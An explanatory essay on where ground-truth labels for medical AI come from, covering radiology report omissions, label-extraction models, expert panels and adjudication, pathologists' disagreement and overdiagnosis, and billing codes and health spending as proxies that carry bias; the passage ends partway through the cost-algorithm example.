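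In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-rays from the images alone, and another group labelled the same studies from the reports alone. This comparison could detect both findings missing from the report labels and findings that appeared only in them. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts and the report readers found 37, with only about 13 in common. For medical devices and foreign bodies, the image readers found 186 cases and the report readers found 81. The report readers found more cases of consolidation, 257 compared with 143.

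When Olatunji and colleagues ran the CheXpert program on the same reports, it added errors of its own. It labeled an enlarged heart 240 times, and only 13% of those labels matched the judgment of the radiologists who had read the text.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger standard for the images, the majority vote of five radiologists on each of CheXpert's 500 test studies. Another radiologist labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. Across eight common categories, average agreement beyond chance between the report labels and the image labels was 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 cases, and the report label was "no" in 101 of them. For pleural effusion, most disagreements went the other way, with 65 cases labelled "yes" from the report and "no" from the image,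 and 11 labelled the reverse.

Both patterns make sense given how radiologists work. A radiologist who has seen last week's scan may write "decreased" effusion when only a trace remains, while a panel with a single image sees too little fluid to call it an effusion. But some of the disagreement came from the study's instructions. The report reader was told to mark only the most specific condition, so they would mark an enlarged heart and leave the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum" blank, while the image panel marked both. That probably explains many of the 223 cases in which the broader label was "yes" on the image and "no" in the report.

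Jain and colleagues then built a program, VisualCheXbert, to predict from a report what a radiologist would see on the image. They trained an image model on CheXpert's labels and applied it to MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Next, they trained a language model to predict the image model's outputs from the written reports. Finally, they adjusted the language model's predictions using the panel's labels.

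VisualCheXbert agreed with the panel better than did the radiologist who had read the reports. The average gain was between 0.12 and 0.21 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of "yes" labels that are right with the share of true cases labeled "yes". More than half of the 0.12 comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the instructions had caused much of the gap. For enlarged hearts the gain was still 0.15 or more. A program can therefore recover some of what radiologists leave out by learning which findings tend to occur together, but it still needed expert readings of images to learn this well.

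### Findings left out on purpose

Many of these omissions are not mistakes. In intensive care, patients may have an X-ray every day, often to check a tube or a drain. Jain and colleagues describe one such X-ray whose report didn't mention an enlarged heart because it wasn't relevant to the patient's care. Doctors may already know about such a finding from earlier scans, and repeating it every day would make new information harder to spot.

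Olatunji and colleagues call these "non-actionable findings" and attribute the overwhelming majority of disagreements between images and reports to them. Their examples include signs of ongoing treatment, findings that have not changed since the last scan, and wear in the spines of elderly patients. Radiologists also sometimes miss findings. In one of Jain and colleagues' cases, a reviewer concluded that the report had wrongly left out a pleural effusion. A reader can seldom tell from the text alone whether the radiologist missed a finding or decided that it did not matter.

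The same judgment can affect labels even when no program extracts them from text. For MURA, a collection of arm and shoulder X-rays, Stanford radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their reports. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 of these studies and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

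A radiologist who decides that a finding is not worth mentioning is making partly a value judgment, based on what matters for one patient's care and the question being asked. If a dataset then labels the unmentioned finding "no", it records that judgment as a factual claim that the finding is absent, and the model learns it as fact.

Suppose that radiologists mention a finding in a share *c* of the patients who have it, and never mention it in anyone else. A model trained on the reports then learns

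probability of a mention = *c* × probability of the finding.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read CheXpert images and found that the original reports omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38%) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%). For enlarged hearts, *c* would be about 0.56, so the model would output about 56% for an image that certainly shows one.

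If *c* is known and is the same for all patients, dividing the output by *c* corrects the problem. But radiologists do not leave findings out at random. If they mention nine in ten enlarged hearts in outpatients but only two in ten in intensive care, a model that can recognize the tubes and wires of intensive care will output 90% for an outpatient and 20% for an intensive care patient whose heart is just as large. The model has learned how often radiologists mention an enlarged heart in each setting, but its users will read the output as the chance that the heart is enlarged.

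Kobayashi and colleagues worked on models that write reports and learn to omit the same findings radiologists do. Their method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent, and corrects the training with an estimate of how common the finding really is. They account for radiologists mentioning severe cases more often than mild ones, but assume that omissions are random among cases of the same kind. This assumption fails in intensive care if radiologists mention the same mild enlargement in one ward but not in another. The method still detected more of the omitted findings than standard training did.

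Whether a model should have this correction depends on its use. A doctor who wants a draft report may prefer one that leaves out what a colleague would leave out, but a researcher counting enlarged hearts needs the model to label all of them.

### Models trained "without annotation"

Some newer systems seem to avoid the labelling problem altogether. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) introduced CheXzero, which "requires no labels except for testing". They trained it on the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR without turning the reports into yes-or-no labels.

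CheXzero has two parts, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. During training, it sees a batch of X-rays and the Impressions that go with them. It adjusts both parts so that the numbers for an image become more similar to those for its own report and less similar to those for the other reports. To test for consolidation, a user compares the image with two short texts, or prompts: "consolidation" and "no consolidation". If the similarity scores are *a* and *b*, the output is

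*p* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

On CheXpert's test set, the model's average AUC for five conditions was 0.889, compared with 0.931 for the best model trained on labels. Its average F1 score was 0.606 and that of three radiologists was 0.619, a difference that could be due to chance. So a model can approach expert performance without separately labelled training images or hand-written rules for extracting labels.

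The model still depended on expert judgment, because radiologists wrote all its training text and it can learn only the distinctions they made there. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be expected to recognize a condition the reports never mention, and that it may do badly if radiologists describe a condition without using the word in the prompt. It also has no protection against omissions. If reports on intensive care patients rarely mention the heart, training matches those images with text that omits it.

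Tiu and colleagues prompted the model with the names of the conditions in the test set, so on CheXpert they used categories that Irvin and colleagues had chosen. Three radiologists had labelled the 200 studies in CheXpert's validation set, and Tiu and colleagues used these labels to choose the training settings, the ten best versions of the model and the cutoff for each condition. They scored the result against the votes of five radiologists. "No labels except for testing" is true of the examples the model learned from, but it leaves out the validation labels, which the paper lists among its limitations.

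One advantage of CheXzero over models with a fixed list of labels is that users can ask about a finding that nobody selected before training. Tiu and colleagues tested it on 57 findings, using radiologist-labelled images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The AUC was at least 0.7 for 38 findings, including six at 0.9 or higher, and below 0.7 for the other 19.

Current models still follow this approach. *SentZero* (2026) also learns from MIMIC-CXR, but it uses the Findings section and drops studies from which it cannot extract any findings sentences. Using the Findings section should recover details missing from the Impression, but not those the radiologist left out of the report. The developers score the model on labelled test sets.

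Other systems start from images alone. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists several, including RAD-DINO and EVA-X. Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026) chose this approach for *RadJEPA* partly because models can inherit "reporting bias" from clinical text. Their model uses the visible part of an X-ray to predict a numerical summary of the hidden parts. It trained on about 840,000 X-rays with no reports or labels, so no radiologist's opinion about any finding shaped this stage of training.

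A model trained on images alone, however, doesn't learn which words describe the patterns it finds. To make such a model write reports, Khan and colleagues connected it to a language model, which they trained on radiologists' reports, and they scored the output against reports too. Learning from images alone can reduce how much a system depends on written opinions, but someone still has to connect a pattern of pixels to the word "pneumonia".

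### Labels from language models

Language models have largely solved the problem of reading the reports. In *CheXbert*, an early example, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on the output of CheXpert's rules and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. On 687 reports from another hospital, the model had an F1 score of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist.

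General-purpose models can now extract labels from reports by following written instructions. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 19 findings. The labelling program in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers 76 kinds of abnormality, up from 13 in an earlier program of the same type. With longer lists, fewer findings go unlabelled for lack of a category.

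*Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of labels extracted from reports in a public collection of chest CT scans. Radiologists labelled 100 reports for 18 abnormalities. Compared with the radiologists' labels, the dataset's original labels had an F1 score of 93.8%, GPT-5.4's labels had 95.1%, and a majority vote of three language models had 96.0%. The main problem with the original labels was how they recorded swollen lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 99 cases where the original label and GPT-5.4 disagreed about these, and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some of the original "yes" labels seem to have come from reports that mentioned only small nodes, which are often harmless.

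People still make the choices that used to be in the rules. Yamagishi and colleagues told the models to count a suspected finding as present, whereas Wang and colleagues had discarded such findings. Both teams treated an unmentioned finding as absent. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven language models and chose Gemini 3 Flash to label its data because that model was relatively "inclusive" in what it extracted, but had no expert labels to show whether the extra findings were correct. The choice of model can thus change how often a dataset marks findings as present, even if nobody sets a threshold.

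Reading the reports more accurately fixes a serious problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the existing labels in both sets. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%. The researchers then checked the reports for the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist had objected. In 64 of these cases, the report supported the objection, so the labeling program had probably misread it.

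That sample would have missed most omissions, though, because five-sixths of its images had a label for some disease. The labels now match what radiologists wrote more closely, but the omissions Kobayashi and colleagues counted are in the reports themselves. A language model that reads a report perfectly will still find no enlarged heart if the radiologist did not mention one. *Med-AR* therefore describes its labels as "weak supervision", and Yamagishi and colleagues warn that theirs do not establish what is on the scan.

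One remedy is to have radiologists check the labels against the images. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used language models to suggest labels from reports. Seventeen chest radiologists then reviewed 1,000 of the X-rays, three to each image, seeing the suggested labels but not the report. For 381 images, at least two of the three accepted every label. The researchers counted "agree mostly" as disagreement and deliberately included difficult cases, so the other 619 do not all contain clear errors. They took the final 200 test images from the 381, so the benchmark excludes every image on which most reviewers had reservations about the labels.

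## Labels from expert panels and biopsies

A radiologist's report leaves out findings the radiologist chose not to mention. A team can avoid this by paying experts to look at the images again and answer a fixed list of questions. It then has to decide what to do when the experts disagree.

### One reader, a vote or a discussion

The cheapest method is a single reading, in which one expert labels each image and nobody learns whether a colleague would have disagreed. In a majority vote, several experts read the image separately and the most common answer becomes the label, so a lone dissenter has no effect. In adjudication, the experts read separately and then discuss the images they disagree on, which gives a dissenter the chance to point out something the others missed. A fourth rule, sometimes called maximum sensitivity, labels the image "yes" if any reader says yes.

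Suppose that each of three radiologists independently notices 75% of fractures and wrongly reports one in 5% of images without a fracture. A majority vote catches 84% of fractures and reduces false alarms to 0.7% of images without one. Labeling an image as a fracture if any radiologist reports one catches 98%, but raises false alarms to 14%. The radiologists' readings are the same under both rules, so whoever picks the rule is weighing missed fractures against false alarms.

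Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, used doctors' votes to label photographs for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. For its development, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. For the larger of two test sets, eight ophthalmologists voted on whether each photograph showed disease serious enough for a referral. At a setting meant for screening, the network identified 97.5% of the cases they had voted referable and cleared 93.4% of the others.

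All eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the non-referable photographs, but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. A four-four tie counted as referable, which favoured referral. Gulshan and colleagues had invited the graders who most reliably repeated their own earlier answers, but such graders can still make systematic errors. The researchers warned that the network might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, and a test scored by the same kind of vote cannot reveal that weakness.

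Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how many cases a majority vote misses. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement. Their consensus put 210 photographs at moderate disease or worse. The majority vote of their separate grades had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and each specialist alone had missed 18% to 26%. Overall, the discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered the grade of 16.

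These figures treat the consensus as correct, though the specialists saw only the photographs. Still, many of the changes look like corrections. One specialist examined the 193 photographs on which the consensus differed from a separate vote by three ophthalmologists. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 disagreements were about whether a mark was an artifact, such as a speck of dust on the lens. Dust can produce the same false sign in many photographs, which makes the error systematic.

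Other disagreements were about definitions. The specialists found that the standard grading scale did not settle whether some photographs with numerous hemorrhages were moderate or severe, so they agreed on more precise definitions. They had also used different rules for swelling at the centre of the retina, which they judged from fatty deposits nearby. They counted deposits within one disc diameter of the centre for the test set, but within two for the photographs used to tune the network. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. An eye with a single deposit at one and a half diameters would be positive in the tuning set but negative in the test set.

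The choice of standard also changed the network's score. A version of the 2016 network had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' vote and 0.942 against their consensus. An improved network reached 0.986 against both. Krause and colleagues had adjudicated grades for only 3,737 of the more than 1.6 million photographs used in development. They used those grades to choose settings such as image resolution, so a panel can influence a model without labelling any of its training examples.

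### When two panels read the same X-rays

*Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes a similar method that Google used for chest X-rays. Three radiologists reviewed each image and discussed their disagreements anonymously online, so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague. Google released the resulting labels for 4,374 images from ChestX-ray14. They cover collapsed lungs, fractures, nodules or masses, and airspace opacities, which are cloudy areas in the lung. Google used the panel's labels to tune and test its models. Most of the training labels still came from reports. A program extracted them for more than 560,000 images, while radiologists looked at about 37,000.

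Agreement within one panel does not show that another panel would agree with it. For *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two separate groups of radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, with three readers from each group per image. The table gives the agreement between the two groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no reliability.

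| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | Any-reader rule | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The main difficulty with fractures is noticing them. Once one radiologist had pointed out a broken rib, the others usually accepted it, which is why the any-reader rule works well for fractures. A dissenter could also persuade the others with a measurement. All but one reader on one panel had called a heart normal, but they changed their minds when the remaining reader compared its width with the width of the chest.

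Edema is harder because radiologists can see the same faint markings and still disagree about whether they amount to disease. Discussion helped, but agreement between the panels stayed low. The second panel still marked more images positive than the first for every finding except fractures, including 50 to 66 more each for opacities, edema and nodules. On one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion. A dataset labeled by either panel alone would not show that disagreement.

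Written instructions can bring experts' thresholds closer together, but the threshold then comes from whoever wrote the instructions. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of teams developing medical imaging AI. The teams' guidelines for labellers ran from two to 87 pages and told doctors which cutoffs to use. When a team wants to miss as few cases as possible, one clinical specialist recommended asking doctors "Can [condition] be ruled out?" instead of how confident they are that it may be present. Another recalled that the best labeller on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. In that person's experience, specialists tend to trust their instincts and disregard the instructions.

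Labels based on a better scan also depend partly on radiologists' judgment. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), radiologists used CT scans to establish which abnormalities a patient had. They then decided whether each one was "reasonably identifiable" on the ordinary X-ray, since some abnormalities visible on CT don't show up reliably on an X-ray.

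### What pathologists see in a biopsy

Researchers often judge scans and other tests against the result of a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. That result also depends on how the pathologist interprets an image.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the diagnoses of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states with those of a panel of three internationally recognized experts. The 240 biopsies fell into four categories: benign without atypia (harmless tissue), atypia (an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancerous-looking cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer (cancer cells that have spread into the surrounding tissue). Each pathologist read 60 biopsies, and 75.3% of the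 resulting 6,900 diagnoses matched the panel's.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Milder diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Panel members' own first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

The test conditions differed from everyday practice, so the overall figure does not measure the error rate there. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. The pathologists had one slide per case and could not ask for more slides, extra stains or a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues also gave them no common definitions, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in criteria rather than skill.

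The experts disagreed too, with all three giving the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases before their discussions. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, they then looked at the disputed slides together through a shared microscope until they reached a consensus. In one case, two of the three had missed a tiny area of invasion that the panel later confirmed, so a majority vote would have labelled that patient's cancer as DCIS.

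Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. A pathologist who disagrees with the panel's consensus has therefore not necessarily misjudged the patient's risk. In 17 cases, the panel had been split and its diagnosis differed from the most common one among the participants. When the researchers used the participants' diagnosis for these cases instead, the results changed little.

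Machine learning also uses labels of this kind. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* (2019), three experienced pathologists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 240 digital slides, using the same four categories. They also agreed on which parts of each slide supported the diagnosis.

### Where cancer begins

The physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch raised a more basic objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Adamson explains in Cancerworld's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that programs for diagnosing cancer learn from the labels of pathologists, who have no gold standard of their own. The two wrote, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. Patients and doctors want to know whether a tumor will cause symptoms, but a slide shows only what the tissue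 looked like on the day of the biopsy.

This matters because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike in an ordinary false alarm, the cells do meet the definition of cancer, but they may grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without noticing them. Treatment can only harm such a patient. Doctors usually cannot identify these patients afterwards, because nobody can observe what a removed tumor would have done.

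Suppose pathologists label 100 lesions as cancer and 20 of them would never cause harm. A model that reproduces every label scores 100% and overdiagnoses the same 20 patients, so it is no worse than the pathologists. Overdiagnosis would increase if faster and cheaper readings led doctors to take more biopsies or look for smaller lesions. It would also increase if the model labeled borderline lesions as cancer when many pathologists would call them harmless. Adamson and Welch considered this likely, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*. Their warning is therefore partly a prediction about how hospitals will use such models. A model's consistency could even reduce overdiagnosis if developers set a strict enough threshold for labeling a lesion as cancer.

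Better data on patient outcomes would help in choosing that threshold, but could not settle it. Imagine that researchers followed untreated women with a certain kind of lesion for 20 years, and 10% developed a dangerous cancer. If doctors call the lesion cancer and operate on everyone who has it, at most ten of every 100 women who have surgery will benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the surgery and the worry are compared with a cancer found later. Two women who accept the same figures can reasonably disagree about this, and a pathologist cannot use knowledge of cells to decide which of them is right.

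Doctors disagree about whether the mildest forms of DCIS should be called cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (2023) reviews the evidence for renaming them. A new name might change what patients and doctors decide to do, even though the cells would be the same. Pathologists would also have to identify the low-risk cases reliably, and all 12 studies of DCIS grading cited in the review found substantial disagreement among them.

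Defenders of pathologists' labels can reply that many categories have a firm basis in biology and prognosis. Invasive cancer has spread beyond the ducts, and pathologists agreed with the panel's diagnosis of it 96% of the time. Elmore and colleagues note that women with atypia or DCIS have a significantly higher risk of invasive cancer later. A model trained on these diagnoses therefore learns real differences between patients.

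This reply works well for clear cases of invasive cancer but less well near the boundaries. An editorial on Elmore and colleagues' study, quoted by CLP Magazine, describes breast pathology as "a biological continuum" on which doctors must impose categories to prescribe treatment. Agreement among pathologists does not prove that the boundary is in the right place. They matched the panel on 84% of DCIS readings, yet the name DCIS is itself disputed. Only following patients can show how much risk a category carries, and people must still decide how much risk is enough to call it cancer.

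In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch proposed training AI to recognize an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They argue that disagreement among pathologists is useful information, because a patient with an early-stage cancer has reason for more optimism if some pathologists doubt the diagnosis.

However, an intermediate category needs two boundaries instead of one, and these can be difficult to draw. Atypia already lies between harmless tissue and DCIS, and pathologists agreed on it less than on the other three categories. The proposal is more promising if the middle category consists of the cases on which pathologists disagree. The label would then record their disagreement, and they wouldn't have to agree on what a borderline cell looks like.

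### Endometriosis and bone marrow

Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The accepted gold standard for diagnosing it used to be surgery, in which a surgeon looked for it inside the abdomen and a pathologist confirmed it. European and Australasian guidelines no longer give surgery that status, according to *The problem with the ‘truth’*. Surgeons cannot see through the outer layer of an ovary, and scar tissue can hide deep lesions. Surgeons also sometimes leave a lesion in place to protect the patient's fertility, or burn it away, so the pathologist has no tissue to examine. Scans are good at finding deep disease but often miss lesions on the surface of organs.

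Combining scans, surgery and pathology into one label could fill some of these gaps. But doctors mostly scan people who have symptoms, and operate only with a strong reason. The paper warns that models trained on such patients will learn to recognize "investigation-worthy" disease and may fail on early or unusual cases. The labels depend on earlier doctors' judgments about whom to examine, and a panel reviewing the images cannot add patients who were never scanned.

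It is also unclear what the label should record. The severity of endometriosis does not match the severity of its symptoms, and current scans cannot reliably show which lesions cause them. A surgeon planning an operation may want to find every lesion, while a patient may mainly want to know what is causing the pain. They need labels that record different things, even for the same scan.

For multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow, Gitau cites the World Health Organization's requirement that abnormal plasma cells from a single lineage make up at least 10% of the marrow's cells. Applying this threshold still takes judgment, because someone must decide which cells to count. Suppose a pathologist examines 500 cells and is certain that 48 of them, or 9.6%, qualify, but finds three more borderline. Counting those three raises the result to 10.2%, and the patient meets the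 threshold.

A few mislabeled cells can matter far more than a model's overall accuracy suggests. Gitau points out that plasma cells may make up as little as 1% of the cells in a sample, so a model could label nearly every cell correctly and still miss most of the cells that decide the diagnosis.

Gitau goes further and argues that two specialists who disagree about a borderline cell may both be right by their own versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. On this view, a model is correct when it agrees with that standard rather than when it matches an independent reality. This describes the labels well, but evidence beyond them could still show that one standard is better than another. If patients just above the 10% line did no worse without treatment than patients just below it, doctors would have a reason to reconsider the line, even if they agreed closely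 on the cells.

Both papers favour soft labels, which record the share of experts who gave each answer. If two of three experts say yes, the label is 67% instead of "yes". This keeps the dissenter's view in the data, and a model can learn which images are hard to judge. The 67% is still the share of experts who said yes, not the chance of disease.

### What experts conclude and how they work

Labels from well-qualified experts can also mislead the people who buy a model. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

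Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing experts' know-what from their know-how. Know-what is the conclusion, such as "malignant". The label leaves out know-how, which is what experts do to reach a conclusion and deal with doubt along the way. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow may look at an earlier scan, read the patient's history, ask a colleague or recommend another test.

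In the glaucoma project covered in Freeman and colleagues' interviews, expert doctors labelled images with less information than they would have in a clinic. They had only a photograph of the retina, whereas an eye doctor seeing a patient also considers age, family history, the pressure in the eye and tests of the visual field. One of the project's clinical specialists said that a diagnosis on so little information would be "clinically unacceptable", though it could be useful for screening.

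A high score can hide this problem. Suppose a tool matches the experts' yes-or-no labels 95% of the time, but 10% of those labels are wrong. The tool's real accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. Doctors with a patient's full record might do better than the labellers, so a tool that equals the labellers could still be worse than the hospital's own staff.

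The study covered one hospital and five tools, so it cannot show how often such disappointments occur. A tool can also perform worse in a new hospital because the patients or equipment differ, even if its labels were sound. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, an article for managers based on 11 months of observation and more than 40 interviews, recommends examining the ground truth behind a tool's reported performance. A buyer of the glaucoma model would need to ask what the labelling doctors could see as well as how qualified they were.

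## Labels from billing codes and health spending

Paying experts to read images again is slow and expensive, but developers can train a model on hospital billing records without asking anyone to label anything. To get paid, a hospital sends the insurer codes for what was wrong with each patient and what the staff did about it. Either these codes or the amounts paid can serve as labels. Both still depend on the judgments of doctors, patients, coders and insurers.

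### How an illness becomes a code

Suppose a man wakes up with a numb arm because he has had a small stroke. Several people make decisions before the word "stroke" reaches a database.

| Step | Who decides | What can change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking care | The patient | He stays at home because the numbness is fading and he can't miss work |
| Testing | The emergency doctor | The doctor suspects a trapped nerve and doesn't order a brain scan |
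| Diagnosis | The doctor, and the radiologist who reads the scan | The scan is unclear, so the doctor writes "possible stroke" |
| Coding | A coder at the hospital | The patient went home the same day, so under American rules the coder must record numbness instead |
| Payment | The insurer or government agency that sets the rates | Some codes bring in more money, so the hospital checks for them more carefully |

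Leaving aside codes for strokes that never happened, the chance that a patient's record will contain a stroke code is

chance of a stroke × chance of seeking care × chance of a test × chance that the diagnosis reaches the record,

where each chance after the first applies to people who had a stroke and got through the earlier steps. Take two patients who each have a 2% chance of a stroke. The first would go to hospital 90% of the time and get a test on 90% of those visits. For the second, the figures are 60% and 70%. If every positive test leads to a code, their chances of a stroke code are about 1.6% and 0.8%. A model trained on the codes would rate the first patient as twice as likely to have a stroke.

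Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that emergency doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. The economists could count missed strokes because later evidence can show that a patient had one even if the first doctor missed it, but for many other conditions there is no later evidence of a missed case.

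Doctors' ideas about a disease also affect whom they test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors tested some patients for heart attacks too readily and others not readily enough. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. A model trained on heart attack diagnoses would underestimate the risk for patients without those signs.

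Payment rules give hospitals and insurers a reason to record more illness. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays a hospital for a stay partly according to the patient's diagnosis codes, and pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. A rise in coding can be due to upcoding, which means using codes for more serious or more numerous conditions than the patient has. It can also make records more accurate, as when a coder adds a kidney disease that the doctor treated but forgot to list. AI software that drafts doctors' notes could have either effect, and researchers could not tell which from the codes alone.

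Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 similar patients with infections, and 50 patients in each have sepsis, a dangerous complication. The first hospital codes only those 50 as sepsis. The second also codes 50 borderline cases as sepsis, which pays better. If the inputs reveal where each patient was treated, a model trained on both sets of records will estimate twice the risk at the second hospital because of that hospital's coding policy.

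### A stroke model that found people who use health care

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used the electronic records of emergency patients to predict which of them would soon receive a stroke diagnosis. Two of the strongest predictors were an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as a doctor would expect. The others were an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, screening for colon cancer, and sinusitis.

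Some of these could have a medical explanation. Frail people, for example, fall more often and may also have more strokes. But it is hard to see how a colonoscopy or a blocked nose would lead to a stroke. All these events enter a record only if someone sees a doctor. Many people with sinusitis never do, and many people skip cancer screening. A patient whose record contains several such entries is probably someone who goes to the doctor readily, has good access to care, or both. The same patient is more likely to go to hospital with a numb arm and receive a diagnosis.

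The inputs and the label therefore have the same flaw. The input "sinusitis" means the patient sought treatment for sinusitis, and the label "stroke" means the patient sought treatment for a stroke and a doctor found it. A model can predict the label well by learning who seeks treatment. Its predictions would still look good in a test on other patients from the same hospital, because the same treatment-seeking habits would affect the test labels.

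"Moral hazard" in the paper's title is an economic term for people using more of a service when insurance covers the cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer worried that models could reproduce and even magnify both such patterns and doctors' mistakes. A hospital that used the stroke model to decide whom to scan would scan more of the people who already get plenty of care and find more strokes among them. The next model would learn from those diagnoses, so people who rarely see a doctor would appear safer with each new model.

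### Spending as a label for illness

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's scores at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and the label its makers had trained it on. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

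The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

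Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If *R* is the score, *C* the later cost and *H* the amount of illness, the findings are

average *C* at a given *R*: about the same for Black and white patients,

average *H* at a given *R*: higher for Black patients.

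Both can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Suppose each condition leads to $5,000 of spending for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $20,000, and a model that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score.

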